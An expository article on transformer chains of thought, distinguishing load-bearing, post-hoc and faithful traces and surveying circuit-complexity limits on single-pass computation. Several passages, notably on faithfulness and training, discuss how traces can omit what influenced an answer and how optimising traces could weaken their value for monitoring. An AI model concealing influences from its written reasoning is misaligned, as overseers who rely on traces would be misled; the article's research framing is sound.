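# Load-bearing and post-hoc reasoning in transformers, and the limits of serial computation

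## Transformers, written reasoning and two ways of training it

A large language model is a program that predicts how a passage will continue by assigning a probability to every piece of text that could come next. To generate text, a computer picks one piece, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Nearly all the leading models use a design called the transformer. Since about 2024, the strongest have written out reasoning before they answer, sometimes thousands of words long. This text is the model's trace, also called its chain of thought.

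*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate over whether traces do real computational work or are mostly decorative. In some experiments, meaningless filler gave part of the benefit of a trace, and in others, some traces left out the true reasons for an answer. But there are also proofs that a transformer can solve some problems with a trace that it cannot solve without one.

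### One forward pass

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. For example, the numbers at the word "it" can take in information about the noun that "it" refers to. A small network then reworks the numbers at each position separately. After the final layer, the numbers at the last position determine the probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

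At any layer, a position can draw on what the layer below computed for that position and for earlier ones. Results therefore move up through the layers and forward in the text, but never down. If layer 40 of a 60-layer model computes a result, layers 41 to 60 can use it at this position and at later ones. Layers 1 to 40 cannot, even when the model moves on to the next token, because the first layer starts again from the token itself. A late result can reach the early layers only by affecting which token the model writes, since that token enters at layer 1 of the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) traces these routes through the network and concludes that the written text is the only channel from later layers to earlier ones.

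A written token carries much less information than the list of thousands of numbers inside the layer, because it is a single choice from a fixed vocabulary, but the model can write many tokens. Serial computation consists of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. Without a written trace, the network's depth limits how many such steps a transformer can do. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), writing T tokens raises that limit to T. A longer prompt does not help in the same way, because it adds parallel computation but no layers. This is why theorists treat one pass as a circuit of fixed depth.

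All this describes a standard transformer, but the strongest current models may differ somewhat. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sends its intermediate results through some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. This would let a result from a late layer return to an earlier one without being written down. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, thought this highly likely but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it. He also quoted the company's chief scientist, who put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A few loops in effect add layers, but they do not remove the limit on serial computation.

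### Following arrows

One small puzzle can illustrate nearly everything in this subject. Someone draws arrows between lettered points, lists the arrows in shuffled order and names a starting point. Where does the path end? Here is a case with eight arrows:

B→E, A→F, K→B, C→H, J→D, F→M, E→J, H→A. Start at C.

The answer is M. The arrows lead from C to H, H to A, A to F and F to M, and no arrow leaves M. The other four arrows form a second path, from K to D, which blocks a shortcut. If all eight arrows formed one path, a solver could find its end without following any arrows, by looking for the only point that no arrow leaves. With two paths, both M and D fit that description, so a solver who guesses between them is right half the time.

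Suppose first that the model must answer at once, so that "M" is the first token it writes. A single forward pass then has to do all the work. In the plainest method, some layer finds that C leads to H, a higher layer uses H to find A, a higher one uses A to find F, and one higher still arrives at M. None of these lookups can start before the one below it has finished. (The layers could save rounds by joining arrows in parallel, C→H and H→A into C→A, but the number of rounds would still grow with the path.)

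The model can write each point as it goes: "H, A, F, M. The path ends at M." Each pass then has one lookup to do. It takes the last letter written, finds the arrow that starts there and writes the letter at the other end. A longer path needs more passes, but still only one lookup per pass.

Researchers use versions of this puzzle under several names. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) call it pointer chasing in *Reasoning About Reasoning*. They prove that a simplified transformer, in which only a little information can flow into each new token, cannot solve the puzzle in general in a single step. It can solve the puzzle with a trace, and the number of tokens it needs grows with the length of the path, regardless of how many other arrows the list contains. Real models write such traces. One in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) follows 31 arrows, one per line, from point 815 to point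 109, and then answers that a path exists.

Even when a model writes down each point on a path, each lookup can still go wrong. *DySCO* (2026) tests models on a path of four arrows hidden in a long list. As the list grows to 32,000 tokens, the share of correct steps falls from nearly 100% to about 20%.

Whether a model needs a trace for a given path depends on the model and its training as well as on the path, so there is nothing special about eight arrows or a path of four. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a lookup table for each step and made it answer immediately. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model chained two or three lookups perfectly and four with more than 75% accuracy. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026), a specially trained model with only four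 billion parameters learned to pick the right one of three branches when the goal was 31 steps away, with 99% accuracy and without writing the steps out. The argument from depth gives reason to expect that every standard transformer fails at some path length, but it does not establish which length.

### Load-bearing, post-hoc, decorative, faithful

A trace, or part of one, is load-bearing when changing or removing it changes the model's answer or its chance of being right. He and colleagues measure this as the accuracy a model loses when its trace is replaced. A trace is post-hoc when the model had in effect settled on its answer before writing it, a usage taken from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham, Chen and colleagues. Steps are decorative when removing or altering them doesn't affect the answer, regardless of when the model settled on it. A trace is faithful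 when it accurately reports what led to the answer.

A reasoning step can be decorative without being post-hoc. For example, a model too weak to do four lookups in one pass might write "The list has eight arrows. H, A, F, M". Deleting the opening sentence doesn't change the answer, M, but without the letters the model has to guess. The letters are therefore load-bearing and the sentence is decorative. The sentence is still not post-hoc, because the model wrote it before it had any answer. Longer traces also mix load-bearing and decorative steps. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found that steps that matter are interleaved with steps that have almost no effect on the answer, and that some of the latter are passages where the model appears to check its own work.

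A stronger model might find M in a single pass and still write "H, A, F, M". Those letters are post-hoc, but they may also be load-bearing. If an experimenter changes them to "H, A, J, D", the model may copy the last letter and answer D. If the experimenter removes them, the model still answers M. So the answer can depend on the trace even though the model doesn't need the trace to find M. Korbak and colleagues draw a related distinction between tasks on which a model has to reason in writing and tasks on which it merely tends to.

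The stronger model's letters may also be faithful. If its layers really did go from C to H to A to F to M, the trace is an accurate record of that computation, written after it happened. If the model had ignored the experimenter's change, the letters would have been both decorative and faithful. Lanham and colleagues note more generally that a post-hoc trace can still be faithful, and that a trace can be unfaithful without being post-hoc.

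Reasoning can be load-bearing without being faithful, and these are the two properties that most need separating. If we add the line "A colleague is fairly sure the answer is D" to the puzzle, the model writes "H, A, J, D" and answers D. No arrow runs from A to J, and without the colleague's line the model would have written F instead of J. If we replace "J, D" with "F, M", the model answers M, so its answer does depend on the letters. But the trace never mentions the colleague, so a reader who found the mistake would put it down to carelessness.

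As the example shows, an answer can depend on the trace even if the trace does not give the reasons for the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measure how tightly the written steps constrain what comes next and do not claim that those steps mirror the computation inside the network. They also cite Turpin and colleagues, who found that models swayed by a biasing feature in the prompt justified their answers without mentioning it, and Chen and colleagues, who found that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. These results show that the models left out something that influenced their answers, but not how far the answers depended on the text. A proof that a task requires a trace does not show that the trace gives the reasons for the answer either, since the theorems of He and colleagues hold for traces that are neither faithful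 nor readable by humans.

### Imitation and outcome reward

Two kinds of training produce the traces of current models. Imitation training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does, to make each next token in existing text more probable. Pretraining does this on an enormous body of text, and supervised fine-tuning does it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as worked solutions. If an example reads "Let me trace the path. H, A, F, M. The path ends at M.", training pushes the model towards "Let me trace the path" in the same way as towards "F", regardless of whether either helps to reach M.

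Outcome reward is a form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model has no text to copy. It writes many traces of its own for the same puzzle, and a checker compares each final answer with the correct one. A rule called the policy gradient then makes every token of an output more likely if the output did better than average, and less likely if it did worse. The reward depends only on the final answer, so "H, A, F, M" earns it because the answer is M, and a page of nonsense followed by M would earn just as much. Korbak and colleagues compare the tokens of the trace in this phase to the numbers inside the layers. Nobody supervises either directly, and both change according to how well they lead to rewarded answers.

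Developers train a reasoning model first by imitation, which teaches it to write plausible working, and then by outcome reward on problems with answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The order matters because reward can only act on traces that the model already sometimes produces, and at the start of the reward phase those are the traces it learned by imitation.

Two kinds of training therefore shape each trace from such a model, and it is not obvious which matters more. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that pretraining on human text inclines the trace towards ordinary readable language, while reasoning training adds an incentive for it to be useful. They think reasoning training has so far shaped traces less than pretraining has, but that this could change if developers scale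 up reasoning training a great deal.

Actual training is less clear-cut than this division suggests. Developers may penalise long traces or reward final outputs that human raters like. Korbak and colleagues point out that rewarding final outputs can also affect the trace, since largely the same weights produce both.

### The hypothesis

One hypothesis is that outcome reward strongly shapes the traces that do computation the answer depends on, while post-hoc traces mostly keep the form the model learned by imitation.

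The arrow puzzle shows why someone might believe it. Among a few hundred sampled traces, "Let me trace the path" opens those with right and wrong answers alike, so training's increases and decreases to its probability roughly cancel. But the letter F after A turns up mostly in traces that end at M, so training raises its probability nearly every time. On this picture, outcome reward consistently raises or lowers a token's probability only if the token affects the answer.

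This picture could be wrong in at least two ways. First, a trace can be load-bearing before the model receives any reward. A model that has learned from good worked examples may already write the right letters and rely on them, which leaves outcome reward little to correct. Second, reward may also affect decorative text, because the update applies to whole outputs. A phrase that happens to accompany successful answers can become more common without contributing to them.

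Developers read traces to catch unwanted behaviour, and Korbak and colleagues warn that scoring a trace directly may make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision. If the hypothesis is right, optimization still affects a trace that is not scored, and it most affects the reasoning that matters most for monitoring.

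## What a transformer cannot compute in a single pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which suggests that a single forward pass cannot follow a long enough path. To prove such limits, theorists compare a transformer with a Boolean circuit, an idealized network of logic gates, because they have decades of results on what circuits with few levels can compute. The comparison yields real limits, but they are easy to overstate, and some problems that appear to require many serial steps can be solved with few layers.

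### Circuits and depth

A Boolean circuit feeds a row of bits (zeros and ones) through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any of them is, and a NOT gate flips a single bit. Wires run only forwards. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest route from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures the time a circuit needs and size measures the hardware.

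A single circuit accepts inputs of only one length. A problem such as "is the number of 1s odd?" therefore needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and what matters is how fast they grow. Theorists usually let the size grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n such as n² or n³. Restricting the depth as well gives three classes:

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. "Constant" means that the same depth does for every n.
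- TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. In effect, a threshold gate counts in one step.
- NC1 allows only gates with one or two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to log n. Doubling the input then adds only a fixed number of levels.

AC0 circuits provably cannot decide whether their input contains an odd number of 1s. TC0 circuits, which add threshold gates, can do this easily, and can also multiply, divide and sort. NC1 contains TC0, because a logarithmic-depth circuit of two-input gates can replace each threshold gate. Most theorists believe that NC1 is strictly larger, but nobody has proved it.

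### One pass as a shallow circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass. They assume that each position at each layer holds at most a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is now the number of tokens. That is enough to store the address of any other token, but not to pack a long prompt into one position. Earlier work had allowed infinite precision, which in principle lets a transformer run any program.

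The proof converts the transformer into a circuit one layer at a time, and its main technique is a lookup table. For a prompt of n = 1,024 tokens, log₂ n is 10, so two positions might together hold 20 bits, which have about a million possible settings, or n². A circuit can use one AND gate to recognize each setting and OR gates to combine their results into the right output. This takes three levels of gates for any function of the 20 bits, and the number of gates stays polynomial in n.

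Within a layer, the circuit uses such tables to score how relevant each token is to each other token, for all pairs at once. It adds up each position's scores, divides by the total to get attention weights, multiplies the weights by the tokens' contents and adds up the results. A last table computes the output of the small network at each position. The tables take nine levels per layer. Each of the two additions sums up to n numbers, where n is the prompt length, and requires threshold gates, which can add n short numbers in some constant number of levels, a. A transformer with d layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d. This depth does not depend on n, so it is constant, as TC0 requires.

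Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a simple program can print the circuit for each n. Without this condition, called uniformity, a circuit family could have the answers to unsolvable problems built in for each input length. They attribute the limit to processing all positions in parallel, which also makes transformers fast to train, and they expect any equally parallel design to have the same limit. The limit is exact for one variant of the transformer. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that fixed-depth transformers can solve every problem in uniform TC0 if they average over their best-matching tokens and have enough blank tokens.

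Real hardware stores numbers in a fixed 16 or 32 bits, however long the prompt. For that case, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* gives a tighter limit, AC0, because of how rounding affects addition. If the machine rounds after every step, a running total with a fixed number of bits can take only a fixed number of values, and repeatedly adding 1 eventually leaves it unchanged. Such a transformer cannot keep count over a long input, or even tell whether the count is odd or even.

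The same work identifies a gap in the TC0 result. Earlier proofs in effect add all n numbers exactly and round once at the end, whereas computers round after each addition, so the total depends on the order. The work shows that the TC0 limit still holds with stepwise rounding for fixed-point numbers, but leaves open whether it holds for floating-point numbers with logarithmic precision.

### Shuffling five objects

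Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out n instructions, each rearranging the cups. The problem is to decide whether every cup ends up back where it started. This is the word problem for S5, the group of all 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. Anyone can solve it by carrying out the instructions in order, remembering only the current arrangement.

The problem is in NC1. Two rearrangements in a row always have the same effect as one of the 120, so any two neighbouring instructions can be combined into one. Combining all the pairs at once halves the list, and after about log₂ n rounds a single instruction remains.

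In 1986 David Barrington proved that the word problem is also as hard as anything in NC1. His construction turns logic gates into shuffles. An AND gate becomes the sequence a, b, undo a, undo b, where a and b are shuffles that stand for the gate's two inputs. If either shuffle is left out, along with its undoing, the cups end up back in place, so they are displaced only if both are present. With five cups, a and b can be chosen so that the result is a shuffle of the same type, which can then be an input to the next gate. With four or fewer, repeated nesting eventually moves nothing. Each level of gates makes the list of shuffles four times longer, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a list of polynomial length.

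Theorists call a problem NC1-complete if it is in NC1 and every other NC1 problem translates into it this cheaply. If a fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision could solve the S5 word problem at every length, TC0 circuits could do so too. They could then solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. The limit therefore rests on the unproved conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. (With constant precision no conjecture is necessary, since AC0 circuits already fail at telling odd from even.)

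Tasks outside algebra also have this structure. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes state tracking, the general task of working out the state of a world after a sequence of actions, and counts the shell game and chess in certain notations among the hardest cases. It also gives short programs in which predicting the next token requires tracking state through every line.

### A limit that needs no conjecture

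Another line of work measures how much information attention can carry, rather than using circuit classes. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that one transformer layer cannot compute f(g(x)) when the functions f and g have large enough domains. Suppose Faye knows f, Grace knows g and Xavier knows the number x. If one layer could compute f(g(x)), these three people could also compute it by exchanging only as many bits as attention passes to the last position, which is too few when the domains are large.

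Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this to several layers and gave the first proof for multi-layer transformers that doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture. Their task is a chain of L table lookups, each using the previous result and a number from the query, which comes at the end of the prompt. They treat each stretch of the prompt as a player and each layer as a round of messages, in which later players question earlier ones and get short replies. The earlier players retain nothing of what the later ones ask, because a position in a standard transformer cannot attend to later text. After each round, many versions of the early tables remain compatible with all the replies. After L rounds, the last player still cannot tell apart versions that have different answers.

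With L + 1 layers, a transformer can do the task at a size that grows only as a power of log n. With L layers, the number of attention heads times their dimension times the bits of precision must exceed a fixed power of n, which grows much faster.

That power is only 1/16 for a single layer, though, and 1/256 for two. If a single layer has 64 heads of dimension 128 and uses 16-bit numbers, the product of those three values is about 131,000, so the theorem would begin to constrain the layer at prompts of about 10⁸² tokens. The proof establishes that depth matters in principle, but it has no direct bearing on a model anyone could build.

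Chen and colleagues' result also does not carry over to transformers in which each position can see the text both before and after it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that proving limits of this kind for such models would imply new lower bounds on constant-depth circuits, which would be a breakthrough. Chen and colleagues avoided that obstacle because information flows only one way in the transformers they studied.

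### Joining arrows in parallel

The arrow puzzle has a shortcut, although it looks like the same kind of chain. Take a longer path of eight arrows: C→H, H→A, A→F, F→M, M→P, P→R, R→T, T→W. In the first round, every arrow joins with the one that starts where it ends. C→H and H→A give C→A, A→F and F→M give A→M, and so on along the path. Each new arrow covers two steps. In the second round, the new arrows join in the same way. C→A and A→M give C→M, and M→R and R→W give M→W. The third round joins those two into C→W.

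| Rounds completed | Steps each arrow covers | Where the arrow from C leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | H |
| 1 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 4 | M |
| 3 | 8 | W |

This method is called pointer doubling. Eight hops take three rounds, 1,024 hops take ten and a million take twenty. If the length is not a power of two, letting the final point lead to itself is enough, because an arrow that would overshoot then stays there. Every point on the list has to update its arrow in every round, including points that turn out not to matter, but attention is good at this kind of parallel work.

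A position can't see arrows listed after it, which complicates doubling. A prompt can get around this by repeating the list once per round, so that each copy looks up its joins in the previous copy. Doubling doesn't help with the chain of Chen and colleagues for a related reason. Its tables can't usefully be joined until the numbers in the query are known, and those come last.

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) analyzed how many layers a transformer needs for a close relative of the puzzle. In their task, a hop goes from a letter to its last earlier occurrence and then to the letter after that. In the string "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final "a" leads to "b" and two hops lead to "c". They construct a transformer that makes k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down) and one attention head per layer. Eight hops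 take five layers, and 1,024 hops take twelve. Assuming a well-known conjecture in distributed computing, they also show that logarithmic depth is necessary. The conjecture is that a network of machines with limited memory needs a logarithmic number of rounds to tell one large ring from two rings of half the size.

A later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), applies repeated joining to any task whose state takes a fixed number of values, such as the five cups. Its transformer needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n instructions, so 32 layers are enough for 64 instructions and 80 for 262,144. At these lengths, networks with as many layers as existing models can in theory solve the standard example of a problem that no fixed-depth transformer can solve at every length.

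The same paper also covers checking whether any path connects two points in a network, which takes 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for n points. By this formula, an 80-layer transformer could handle networks of about two billion points. But the construction also needs n³ blank tokens, which is already about two million for 128 points, so prompt length would limit the size of the network long before the number of layers did.

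### Shortcuts that training finds

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied both questions for automata, machines with a fixed number of states that move from one state to another with each input symbol. They call a solution a shortcut if it needs far fewer layers than the input has symbols. The pairwise joining described above always gives a shortcut of logarithmic depth. For many automata, a constant number of layers is enough. In the simplest case, a light switch that someone flips repeatedly, one layer can count the flips and check whether the total is odd. Constant depth is impossible only for automata that contain shuffles as complex as those of five objects, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ.

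Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the one for S5, the best of 20 runs with enough layers got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences, but training was unstable.

The learned shortcuts also generalized poorly. On the light-switch task, accuracy dropped when the proportion of flips differed from that in training, apparently because the network had never seen those totals. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. Training the model to write out intermediate states, with attention biased towards recent tokens, fixed both problems.

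Other experiments closely match the theory. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers on up to 16 hops and found that each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops they could handle. Four layers handled 4 hops, five handled 8 and six handled 16. The attention patterns corresponded to the intermediate results of the doubling method.

Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on the word problem for A5, the group of 60 rearrangements of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps. This problem is just as hard as the word problem for S5. Doubling the sequence length a network could track took about 4.8 more layers, slightly more than the four in their construction. Doubling the network's width let it track only about seven more symbols.

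Pretrained language models can learn such methods too. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained or fine-tuned language models to compose shuffles and found that each model learned one of two mechanisms. Some models composed the shuffles hierarchically. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which eliminates half of the possible results, and then used hierarchical composition to choose among the rest.

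In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, shallow transformers that answered the S5 problem directly mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing among five numbers. But a failure in training does not show that the architecture was incapable, because depth, the form of the training signal and the number of attempts all affect whether a network finds a shortcut.

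### Problems with no known shortcut

Doubling works because joining two arrows gives another arrow no bigger than either of them, so the process can repeat indefinitely. With five cups, a combined instruction is still one of 120 possible instructions. But if the state is a memory of 1,000 bits and each step changes it in some arbitrary way, a network that joins two steps before knowing the state would in general have to record the outcome for each of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. If the steps have no helpful structure, the only known approach is to carry them out in order.

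Evaluating a general circuit is the standard example. The prompt lists the gates and input bits, and the model must give the output. If the circuit has 1,000 levels, each gate may depend on a gate in the level before, and no known method evaluates every such circuit in substantially fewer than 1,000 rounds. The problem is complete for P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that even a transformer whose depth grew as a power of log n could not solve it unless P equals NC, the class of problems that parallel machines can solve in that much time. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ either, but few theorists expect them to be equal.

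Some P-complete problems resemble everyday reasoning. One is to decide whether a set of facts and rules is consistent, where each rule has the form "if these things hold, then so does that one". A conclusion may depend on a long series of earlier conclusions, each combining several others. If every conclusion depends on just one earlier conclusion, the problem reduces to following arrows, which doubling can handle.

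It isn't always obvious whether a problem is inherently serial. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* tests transformers on repeatedly squaring a number and taking the remainder after division by p. Cryptographers believe there is no shortcut for a large modulus that nobody can factor. But the experiments used primes below 1,000, and for a prime p one can first reduce the exponent modulo p − 1, which removes most of the serial work. The paper acknowledges that its setup does not strictly satisfy the hardness assumption. That shallow networks failed on this task is therefore better evidence about what they learn than about what they could compute.

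### From growing inputs to a particular model

Membership in TC0 describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it cannot by itself rule out a specific model solving a specific task. Any particular model has a fixed context window and faces only finitely many prompts, all of which a gigantic lookup table of depth three could in principle answer. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* acknowledges that transformers might easily solve the supposedly impossible problems when n is small. Saying anything about a model with 80 layers requires actual numbers for depth, width and length. The precise formulas above mostly show how a transformer can succeed. The numerical bounds that show when it must fail, like the one with the sixteenth root of n, are far too weak to apply to such a model.

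A second gap lies between the worst case and the typical case, since even if no shallow circuit solves every instance of a task, one may still solve nearly all of them. For this reason, He and colleagues define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that shallow circuits can reach. For the A5 word problem, the ceiling is chance accuracy once the lists are long enough.

Inserting random shuffles between the instructions and immediately undoing them can disguise any list of shuffles as a random one with the same outcome, so there is no easy majority of instances to do well on. This result also depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, since otherwise shallow circuits could solve the problem outright. When He and colleagues trained small transformers to answer without a reasoning trace, accuracy held up to a certain length and then collapsed. Networks with more layers reached greater lengths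 before this happened. Few practical tasks have a known limit, and nobody knows the limit for ordinary mathematics problems.

The hard cases also tend to be rare in ordinary text. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) attributes transformers' success partly to their ability to reread the whole input, which often lets them look up a state instead of tracking it. If a story mentions that Anna put the keys in the drawer, the model can later answer where they are with one retrieval, no matter how many other things have moved since.

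A limit on what a transformer can compute holds whether it is trained by imitation or outcome reward, because no setting of the weights solves the problem. A construction shows that some setting does, but training may still miss it. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, note that earlier proofs about what gradient descent learns covered only tasks inside TC0. Their own guarantee for an NC1-complete task is for a model that writes out its steps.

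What a transformer can compute in theory can far exceed what it learns to compute. Twelve layers are enough in theory for 1,024 hops, yet Claude Opus 4.5 made mistakes at four lookups when answering immediately. A proof that a problem lies outside TC0 is therefore weak evidence that a given model needs its trace at ordinary lengths. If the problem has a logarithmic shortcut and the model has learned it, the model may determine the answer before writing the first word of the trace. That is much less likely for a long computation with no known shortcut, such as evaluating a deep and irregular circuit.

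## What written intermediate steps add

A trace gets around the limit on depth because each written token starts a new pass through the model. The amount of serial computation this adds depends on how many tokens the model writes.

### Writing a state and reading it back

In the arrow puzzle, the state is the latest point reached. After the model has written "H, A", an attention head compares A with the starting point of every arrow on the list and copies F from the best match, A→F. The next pass no longer needs C or H, so a few layers are enough for a path of any length.

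Tracking the five cups also requires counting. The state is the current arrangement, and the next arrangement depends on both the current one and the next instruction. The model can find an arrow by its first letter, but to update the sixth arrangement it has to find the seventh instruction by its place in the list. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, construct a transformer that does this for any automaton. At each position in the trace, the transformer attends equally to the start marker and the tokens written so far. The marker contributes 1 and the other tokens 0, so the average is a fraction such as 1/7, which encodes the count. The transformer computes each instruction's place in the list in the same way.

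The transformer then has to match equal fractions. It turns each fraction x into a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of (x, 1). The dot product of two such vectors is exactly 1 only if the fractions are equal. Unequal fractions can come close, with 1/3 and 1/4 giving 0.997, so the construction relies on attention that selects only the best match. Once the model has the instruction and the last arrangement, the small network at that position computes the new arrangement. A list of n instructions takes n + 1 written tokens.

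The same idea extends to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states. The transformer writes one token per step that records only the change: the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. Copying out the whole tape after every step would make the trace far too long.

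Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and the first three tokens record "write 1, move right", "write 0, move right" and "write 1, move left". The transformer takes the fourth step as follows:

1. It adds up the moves, +1, +1 and −1, which puts the head at cell 1.
2. It looks for the latest earlier step at which the head was at cell 1, which is the second.
3. It reads the symbol written at that step, a 0. (If there had been no earlier visit, the cell would be blank.)
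4. It combines the 0 with the current state, which is in the last token, and writes the next change.

The prompt serves as the machine's input, and a separate lookup reads it. A computation of t steps therefore takes t tokens, plus the tokens of the answer.

The construction assumes that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the total length and that attention averages only over the best-matching positions. It also assumes that each position can attend to earlier positions but not itself, so the search for the last visit does not find the current one. Finally, it assumes that the network can normalize a chosen part of a position's numbers, whereas standard designs normalize all of them together.

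Real models don't quite satisfy these assumptions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* points out that Meta's Llama 2 reads up to 4,096 tokens but uses a number format that cannot represent 257, so it cannot average exactly over 257 tokens. The assumption about attention matters less than it once did. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result that ordinary softmax attention, the kind real models use, can also simulate any Turing machine if the trace can be as long as necessary.

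### One gate per token

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* has the transformer simulate a circuit instead of a Turing machine, and the construction needs only a fixed number of bits per number. The trace lists the values of the circuit's gates in order. The encoding of each position stores the type of the next gate and the addresses of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, the small network computes the gate's output, and the model writes it as a 0 or a 1. That output is then available at layer 1, however deep the gate is in the circuit. According to Huang and colleagues, two layers are enough for this.

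The paper defines CoT[T(n), d(n), s(n), e(n)] as the class of problems that constant-depth transformers can solve on inputs of length n by writing T(n) tokens before the answer. The transformers may use d(n) numbers per position, with s(n) bits for each number's digits and e(n) bits for its exponent, all up to constant factors. The main theorem is that any problem solvable by circuits with T(n) gates is in CoT[T(n), log n, 1, 0].

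With polynomially many tokens, this class equals P/poly, the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve. P/poly is larger than P because it allows an unrelated circuit for each input length. The transformer class likewise allows a different transformer for each length, with the circuit stored in its position encodings. Merrill and Sabharwal use one transformer for all lengths, so their class equals P.

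According to another theorem in the paper, a transformer that writes T tokens has the same power as a circuit with about T + 1 very large gates, each able to compute anything in TC0, the class that limits a single pass. This assumes that the number of values per position can grow polynomially and the precision logarithmically. With no written tokens, the transformer can compute only what is in TC0.

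### How power grows with the length of the trace

| Tokens written for an input of length n | Problems a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | All automaton problems, and everything a Turing machine can do in linear time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic trace adds so little because a circuit can check every possible trace in parallel. Suppose the prompt has 1,024 tokens and the model writes ten more, each a 0 or a 1. There are only 1,024 possible traces. For each one, the circuit can check in parallel whether the transformer would have written each of the ten tokens after the ones before it. Exactly one trace passes every check, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. With 1,000 written tokens, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, too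 many to check this way. This argument is about growth with prompt length, so ten more passes can still make a large difference to a particular network with few layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove limits on what longer traces add by bounding the time and memory an ordinary computer needs to simulate the transformer. If the prompt has n tokens and the trace has t, each of the n + t positions attends to at most n + t others, so the simulation takes about (n + t)² time, ignoring logarithmic factors. It needs only about t + log n memory, t for the trace and log n for working space, because the computer can recompute everything inside the layers from the prompt and the trace instead of storing it.

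These limits don't determine exactly what a transformer can compute with a trace of linear length. It can compute everything a Turing machine can in linear time, but nothing that takes much more than quadratic time or more than linear memory. For traces of polynomial length, the upper and lower limits match, because the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Tomlinson and colleagues note that a transformer with a polynomial trace therefore can't solve an NP-hard problem, such as the hardest scheduling problems, unless P equals NP.

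### Four tasks, with and without written steps

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* also tested these ideas by training small transformers from scratch on four tasks:

- adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by p
- composing shuffles of five objects
- repeatedly squaring a number and taking the remainder
- evaluating a random circuit

The networks varied in depth but always had 512 numbers per position and eight attention heads. Each trained for a million steps on fresh examples.

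One group of networks learned to give only the answer, and a second learned to write the intermediate results first. If the task is to square 2 repeatedly, keeping the remainder after division by 997 each time, these results are 4, 16, 256 and 731. A third group had to predict the same results at positions within the prompt but could not read them back. Written steps give a network both more to learn from and extra serial computation. The third group got only the first benefit, so comparing it with the second helps isolate the effect of the extra computation.

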